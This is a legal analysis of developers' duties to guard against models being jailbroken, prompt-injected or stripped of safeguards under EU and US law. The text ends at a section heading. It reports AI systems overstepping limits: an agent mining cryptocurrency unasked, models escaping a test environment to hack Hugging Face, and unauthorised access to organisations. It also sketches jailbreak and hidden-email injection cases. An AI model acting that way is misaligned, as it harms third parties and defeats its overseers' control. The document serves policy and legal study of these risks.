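# Legal duties on AI developers to guard against models being manipulated into harmful or illegal acts

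## What does it mean to manipulate a model, and which kinds of law apply?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to instructions in ordinary language. Many models can now also send messages, buy things and move files when given access to an email account, a browser or a payment card, and people then tend to call them agents or assistants. A model that can write software can also help someone break into computer systems. The companies that train models therefore teach them to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for abuse. Any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions is a safeguard. People try to get around safeguards, and some succeed. The law on what these companies must do beforehand to protect the public, and what they owe people who are injured, is new and contested. ABC News reported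 on December 3, 2026, in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, that a coalition of state and local prosecutors was urging AI companies to do more to keep people from planning shootings with their services.

A developer trains a model and releases it or offers access to it, while a deployer builds the model into its own product or service. Sometimes one firm does both, but often the two are separate, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and classification of attacks for NIST, the US standards agency. Many products may use the same model, so a weakness in it can turn up in all of them.

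### Four situations

A jailbreak is input by a user that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and the user is the wrongdoer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had jailbroken its model Claude and used it against thirty targets around the world. The hackers got into a small number of them, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a study of how criminal law deals with AI agents.

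In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user's wishes. This works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing reliably marks the text of an email as data rather than instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by users. The narrower sense is the useful one for legal purposes, because a user who jailbreaks a model is a culprit, while the user of a hijacked assistant is usually a victim.

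Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers set by training. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and a little further training can remove their refusals. Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention" and note that it can also happen when a developer keeps the parameters private but lets customers retrain the model through a public service. With a downloaded model, however, the developer cannot see what the altered copy is doing or switch it off.

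Sometimes users get help with harmful acts just by asking, without bypassing any safeguards. Before a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas, he asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people ask about fireworks for ordinary reasons. A test that Krook cites is more worrying. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as users planning violent attacks and asked ten chatbots about locations and weapons. Eight of the ten helped in over half of their responses. Calling this manipulation is a stretch, but it belongs here because a developer whose model helped on request cannot say that a clever user defeated its precautions.

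In each of these situations, someone wants the model to do what it ends up doing. A model that misbehaves unprompted is a different problem. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In a milder but real case, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training, which no one had asked it to do. Krook counts third-party attacks among the causes of such "misalignment", and a hijacked assistant may look the same from the outside as one that misbehaves on its own. The difference matters for assigning blame, because an injected instruction comes from someone with a motive, whom a court could in principle convict or order to pay.

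### Two invented cases

In case A, a man jailbreaks a chatbot that refuses to help with violence, gets the help he wants and injures his neighbour. In case B, a woman lets an AI assistant manage her email. A thief sends her a message containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the message while sorting her inbox and sends her private files to the thief.

| Party | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
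| Developer | The company that trained the chatbot's model | The company that trained the assistant's model |
| Deployer | The business that runs the chatbot, perhaps the developer itself | The business that sells the assistant |
| User | The man | The woman |
| Attacker | The man | The thief |
| Victim | The neighbour | The woman |

The neighbour never used the product or agreed to any terms of service. The woman is a customer, so she has a contract to sue on, but the company can use that contract to limit what it owes her. The general duty to take care, as van der Merwe and colleagues describe it, protects people's bodies and property, with narrower duties for things like reputation and distress. It covers the neighbour's broken arm but may not cover the woman's copied files, since she still has them.

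### Duties before harm, liability after it

A legislature can tell developers in advance what to do, such as test a model before release or publish a safety plan. Officials then check, and they can penalise a company that has not complied even if nobody has been harmed. The European Union's AI Act works like this, and so does SB 53, California's law on the most capable models. Under liability law, by contrast, someone who has been harmed sues, and a court decides afterwards whether the company must pay. The threat of paying is supposed to make companies careful before any harm occurs.

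Liability has the advantage of covering problems that no official foresaw. A court looks at what happened and at what the company could have done about it. But the neighbour in case A may never find out that a chatbot was involved. Even if he does, he must show that the developer's choices led to the model's behaviour and that this behaviour led to his injury. Lawsuits take years, and most end in a settlement that creates no precedent. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so the prospect of damages does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues generally favour liability, but for these reasons they would choose regulation if they could have only one. They were writing in May 2024, when the United States had hardly any regulation of AI developers.

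The two systems also interact. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong, sometimes conclusive, evidence of carelessness, but compliance does not normally shield a company from liability.

Most of the legal argument about cases A and B turns on four kinds of liability.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of injury the law compensates. The level of precaution the law requires is called the standard of care. In case A, the neighbour would have to show what a careful developer would have done and that it would probably have stopped the man. He would also have to answer the objection that the man's crime, not the developer's omission, caused the injury.

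**Strict liability** makes a defendant liable for harm caused by certain activities, however careful it was. The claimant must prove only that the defendant engaged in such an activity and that the activity caused the harm. American courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals, and are slow to add to it.

**Product liability** covers injuries from defective products. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the maker's hands and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but it is only partly so, and the mix varies from state to state. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a bottle that left the factory cracked, however careful the manufacturer was. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself that makes a product unreasonably dangerous.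 Proving one often depends on whether the maker could reasonably have designed the product more safely, a test much like negligence. It is also disputed whether a model counts as a "product" at all.

**Criminal liability** is a matter between the defendant and the state, and its aim is to punish. A prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant usually needs to show only that her version is more likely than not to be true. For most crimes, the prosecutor must prove both a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*).

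Several of these kinds of law can apply to a single event. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University. After prosecutors read the alleged gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, in April 2026. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, then filed a civil suit against the company on June 1, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. A woman has also sued OpenAI in federal court over the shooting. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Law360) reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That reply addresses the private claim but does not settle the criminal question, which depends on what people at the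 company knew and intended.

### Why "illegal acts" is hard to define for software

When Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The announcement also sets out the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Treating ChatGPT as a person is difficult, however. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) notes that attributing a wrongful act to a computer system is fairly simple, but attributing a mental state to one is much harder.

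In an English case, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it answered, "I'm impressed." Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. English law sets a low bar for what counts as encouraging a crime. By Krook's account of a 1997 appeal, a husband who hears that another man means to kill his wife and replies "oh goody" has said enough. The chatbot's words would probably have met that bar if a human had spoken them. But an accomplice must also intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot has no such intention. The judge who sentenced Chail found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether anyone besides Chail was to blame for them.

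Intent can be the only thing that makes an act a crime. The assistant in case B is meant to send files, and sending the same message with the same attachments can be routine work or theft, depending only on what somebody knew and wanted. The law also varies by country. Spreading disinformation is a crime in Greece but mostly lawful in the United States, and one model serves users in both.

The law can focus on the people around the software rather than the software itself, and this works well when those people are the attackers. Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through someone who does not know what is happening. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, she handed it to their child, and the child died. The court convicted him of murder, but not her. The thief in case B is in much the same position as Saunders, and the man in case A injured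 his neighbour himself.

Criminal liability is harder to establish for companies. A firm can commit a crime in American law, but, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, the law attributes a human employee's guilty mind to the firm, so someone there must have had one. A prosecutor cannot treat the model as that employee either. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds an apparent consensus among scholars that AI agents are not agents under the common law. Florida's subpoena to OpenAI, which demands organisation charts and the company's policies on users who threaten others, is consistent with a search for an employee with a guilty mind. Krook would expect the developer in case A to escape criminal liability, because the safeguards that the man defeated are evidence that the developer did not intend the crime. He finds that perhaps no one is criminally liable when a model misbehaves unprompted.

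That conclusion applies only to criminal law. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a careless developer would owe damages in both situations, since negligence requires no intent. Legislatures can also create crimes with a weaker mental-state requirement, or none. Krook recommends strict liability offences for developers where the harm is to the public at large. In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties, including fines and suspension of activity in Florida, for any company with "practical control" over an AI product that takes part in a crime. CBS News reports in *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* that the state's legislature will not consider the idea before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

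California and New York have tried a different approach. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This avoids having to find that the model has a mental state, but it leaves open what mental state to attribute to the hypothetical human. A person in the assistant's place in case B would be like a secretary who sends confidential papers to a thief because she believed a forged letter, and she would not have stolen anything. A court could read the words more loosely, as covering outward conduct alone. Negligence and product liability avoid this problem because neither requires the model to have broken any law. They depend on the precautions the company took and the product it released.

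## What must developers test for under European Union law?

In the European Union, a developer's duty to test its model against manipulation comes mainly from Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers only the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". According to Standard Intelligence's guide to the Act, the Act presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train the model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model. Developers of other models have no duties under Article 55, even if their models are easy to jailbreak.

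The definition of systemic risk limits the duty further. The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Explaining how to pick a lock would not count, since much weaker models can do that. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it affects health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance through the many products that use one model.

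### The duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also carry out and document adversarial testing as part of this evaluation, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave to find and fix its weaknesses. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage, adds that developers should evaluate a model above all before it first goes on the market, and that the testers may be the developer's own staff or independent outsiders.

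The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model. Suppose a developer finds a universal jailbreak (a single input that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), documents it carefully and releases the model unchanged. It has done its testing but has probably failed to mitigate the risk. Article 55 sets no pass mark for testing or mitigation, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

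The developer must also provide cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on, which mostly means preventing theft of the model's parameters. Jailbreaking a model doesn't involve copying its parameters, so it falls under testing and mitigation instead. Finally, the developer must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

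### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is less than a page long, and most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models.

The Code defines "state of the art", a term Article 55 leaves undefined, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers of these models currently accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. On this reading, a company cannot defend its tests by showing that its competitors run the same ones. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

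The standard also rises without any change to the law, because a test that was state of the art last year may no longer be good enough once researchers publish a stronger way of attacking models. A company that signs the Code must revise its report on a model if better evaluation methods cast doubt on its earlier conclusions. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review its general safety framework at least once a year.

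Article 55 requires testing protocols to be both standardised and state of the art. These requirements can conflict, because a protocol is usually no longer the newest by the time it is standardised. Samwald and colleagues favour the newest protocols. A court interpreting the Act could accept older ones, since the Code's definition of "state of the art" does not bind it.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. How robust they must be depends partly on how the company releases the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, limiting access to vetted users and holding back the parameters at first. Several of these do little for an open-weight model, since a filter on the developer's servers does not protect a copy on someone else's computer. Its developer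 would have to find safeguards that survive retraining, or show that the risk is acceptable even if someone removes them. The Code's definition of a "model" supports this reading, since it generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

Evaluations must be rigorous enough for other researchers to reproduce, and their results must hold outside the laboratory. The Code suggests using large samples and repeating tests with prompts and safeguards of varying strength. Testers must also try to draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation, because a weak attempt makes a model look safer than it is. The company then tells the AI Office how it carried out the elicitation, what resources its testers had, and how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs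 from each relevant evaluation so that officials can judge the results themselves.

Under the Code, a company protecting its model's parameters must consider, among other potential thieves, a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The provision on jailbreaks has no such description of attackers, so the developer has to work out from its own risk scenarios who might attack the safeguards and with what resources.

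A company must give the AI Office any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model. If it used none, it must justify this under one of two exceptions. After release, it must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through this process. Access to both versions lets evaluators see how much of the model's safety depends on safeguards that someone might bypass. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

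The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It divides each of the main risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It then adds a safety margin in case, for example, tests miss an ability or people circumvent safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model, improve its safeguards and assess the risk again. If the risk is acceptable, the company can go ahead without waiting for approval. It must normally give the AI Office its reasons by the time the model goes on the market, and it must say under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold.

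This arrangement makes sense to the extent that the developer knows its model best, but it also lets a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model decide how much risk the public should bear. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

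**Incidents.** The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

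The company must later explain what caused the incident, including the inputs involved and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Submitting a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

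Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under Article 55, but they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories can instead rely on the Code, and the Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

Signing the Code brings a modest legal advantage. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In July 2026 the EU adopted the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act. An explanatory passage in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has complied. Official European technical standards do create that presumption for the duties they cover. Signing therefore gives much less protection than a safe harbour, a rule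 that protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions.

### High-risk systems and outside attackers

Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which are either finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring or AI components that protect safety in products such as medical devices. These systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses, whether or not anyone has shown a systemic risk. For example, companies must guard against an applicant who hides instructions in a CV so that a hiring system ranks her first. It is less clear whether a user who jailbreaks a system he has permission to use counts as an outsider.

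The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", even if another firm trained the model inside it. A provider may not be able to fix a weakness in another firm's model, so the amended Act requires it to have a written agreement with the model's developer on the information, technical access and help it needs. Developers of general-purpose models cannot avoid this requirement by releasing the models under a free and open-source licence.

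The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then generally does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The omnibus also states explicitly that a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, counts as meeting those in Article 15.

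### The ban on systems without safeguards against sexual deepfakes

The omnibus that postponed those rules also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation of the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images had appeared there. That investigation was under another law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

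Besides apps made for the purpose, the ban covers any general system that a company markets if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The company must allow for foreseeable misuse and correct any misuse that it observes or that others report. According to an explanatory passage in the regulation, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and must demonstrably either prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. A company that used the latest methods would still fail this test if ordinary users could easily get round them.

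Developers have to anticipate only circumvention that requires no "significant technical modification". This clearly includes jailbreaks that rely only on wording, but probably not retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals, although that depends on how courts interpret "significant" once tools make such retraining easy. Even for open-weight releases, developers may have to take reasonable corrective measures when they learn of such misuse.

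For this material, the law comes close to imposing a general duty to make systems resist jailbreaks. The duty applies regardless of the size of the model or the scale of the harm, even if there is only one victim. The EU has no equivalent rule for chatbots that help people plan assaults.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks. Under Article 101, it can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according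 to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

To use these powers, the AI Office needs people who can find weaknesses that a developer's own testers missed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team, given that each new model may need fresh tests.

On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.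 Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

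Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not fined either company over the incidents.

These cases may depend on whether the Act applies inside a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and lawyers disagree with the Commission's apparent view. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model, and the evaluations it requires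 are supposed to happen largely before release. The better reading may be that a developer who intends to market a model must manage its risks during development, but no court has confirmed this. No one had tricked the models in these cases into attacking other organisations, and the Commission has not yet brought an Article 55 case against a developer whose safeguards a user or outsider defeated.

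### Cases A and B

Case A was the man who jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour. If the chatbot runs on a systemic-risk model, its developer must have carried out adversarial testing, but perhaps not for this. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

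Help with a single assault is not among these risks. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples it must consider include violent or illegal content. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users arguably creates a risk to public security if it will help any of them plan an attack. But the risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and a weaker one could have given the man much the same advice. A developer that tests thoroughly for help with biological weapons could probably comply without ever testing for help with beating up a neighbour.

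The reporting duty is wider. If the developer learns that its model was involved and the injury amounts to serious harm to health, the Code gives it 15 days to report, even though only one person was hurt. By contrast, if the man had used the chatbot to make a fake nude picture of his neighbour, the new ban would have required the company offering the chatbot to have adequate safeguards against such use.

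In case B, a woman's AI assistant followed instructions hidden in a thief's email and sent him her files. The argument for a systemic risk is somewhat stronger here, because one message may work on every assistant built on the same model. The developer must also consider the software that others are likely to build its model into, and an email program is an obvious example. But much weaker models can be tricked in the same way, and the Code's main cyber risk concerns large, sophisticated attacks.

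Article 55 does not apply to the business that sells the assistant if that business did not train the model. Article 15 does not apply either, because an ordinary email assistant is not a high-risk system, though the article would otherwise suit the case well, since the thief is an outsider who altered what the system did. The omnibus specifies that software used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The woman's best argument under EU regulation may therefore come from data protection law, which continues to apply alongside the AI Act. Article 55 does not entitle her or the neighbour to compensation, so they would have to rely on the Union's product liability law and national courts.

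## What must developers do under United States law, and what is Congress considering?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55. The main duties come from California law and, starting January 1, 2027, New York law. Both states require less than SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024 that would have made developers take "reasonable care" to keep their models from causing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but it remains a useful example of a duty of care written for AI developers.

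### The duty of care that California rejected

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, according to the text published by AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Its computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

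The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence
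- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Under the bill, a developer's duties extended to many altered copies of its model, and the alterations it had to consider included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". The developer's safety plan had to describe how its tests assessed that risk. The developer of an open-weight model could not have met this duty by testing only the version it published. Reasonable care might sometimes have meant keeping a dangerous model's parameters private.

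To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these would have been conclusive, so a company with a typical plan could still have lost if the whole industry was careless.

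The attorney general could have sued for damages and, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that rules for only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored where a model was used and so applied strict standards even to basic functions.

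Newsom's first objection has some merit, since a small model with weak safeguards may be easier to jailbreak than a well-protected large one. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the largest ones without a statutory duty of care. His second objection seems weaker, because the duty concerned only catastrophic harms. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might be warranted. He wanted any such law to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

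### What California and New York require instead

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53. Although Newsom had objected to size thresholds, SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its most extensive duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

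New York followed with the RAISE Act. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, the law firm Davis Polk reports. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the ban.

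| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
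| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

*SB 53*, as published by GovBuddy, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews their adequacy before release, and how it uses outsiders to check whether they work. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send California's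 Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

A developer that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalties in both states' laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine for ignoring these duties.

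New York also requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their owners, and help pay for the office. Developers that fail to file face penalties of up to $1,000 a day. The office can write rules, which may require companies to report or publish more information.

### A plan to follow, with no minimum level of robustness

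Neither law mentions jailbreaks or sets a level of resistance that safeguards must reach, and a developer may choose its own tests. The developer must explain how it applies safeguards and reviews their adequacy, but the state has no power to reject that explanation on the grounds that the safeguards are weak.

The duty to comply with the framework still matters because it makes a company's promises legally enforceable. Suppose a framework states that outside experts will attack a model's safeguards for 200 hours before every release. If the company stops them after 100 hours and releases the model, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody has been hurt. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, the same conduct would be much harder to penalise. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to make vague promises, though legislators presumably wanted specific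 ones.

New York does require companies to describe their approach "in detail", and both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It can still lower its own standards this way, because the statutes do not require anyone to accept its justification.

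A developer also does not always have to tell the state when it learns that its safeguards have failed. The "critical safety incidents" it must report include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's parameters or from loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. They do not include a universal jailbreak that researchers find before anyone uses it. SB 1047 could have covered such a discovery, because it would have required a report within 72 hours if the "critical failure" of technical controls demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

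The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help unlocked by a jailbreak. But it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step is supervising it, so the resulting attack may fall outside the definition even if it causes billions of dollars in damage. SB 1047 would have covered instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure as well as attacks by the model itself.

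The neighbour's injury in case A and the stolen files in case B are far too small for either law to apply. But if the thief's trick worked on every assistant built on the same model, a single attack might cause over $1 billion in losses, and both laws include intangible property when counting losses. Whether the assistants' conduct would amount to "theft" is uncertain, for the same reasons that it is hard to attribute a crime to software.

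Neither law gives victims a way to claim compensation. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that state's law, and New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue. Both preserve people's rights under other laws, including negligence law. New York's also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as a jailbreaker, was responsible for the harm.

### The first alleged breaches

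In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group said it had not done so. The allegation concerns missing documents, so even if it is correct, it does not show that the models were unsafe or easy to manipulate.

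California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI over its models' attack on the company Hugging Face. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He sued the company in a San Francisco court on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

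The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. It does not cite SB 53, though the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part. Still, the choice of laws suggests that older, broader ones may be more useful to a prosecutor than a statute about publishing plans.

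The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments it had assured the public were strictly controlled. Like the EU's inquiry into the same attack, the case does not involve a jailbreak. The state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" could still help later claimants if a court accepts it, because a developer that knows what its models can do may struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen their misuse.

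### AB 316 and the defence that the AI did it

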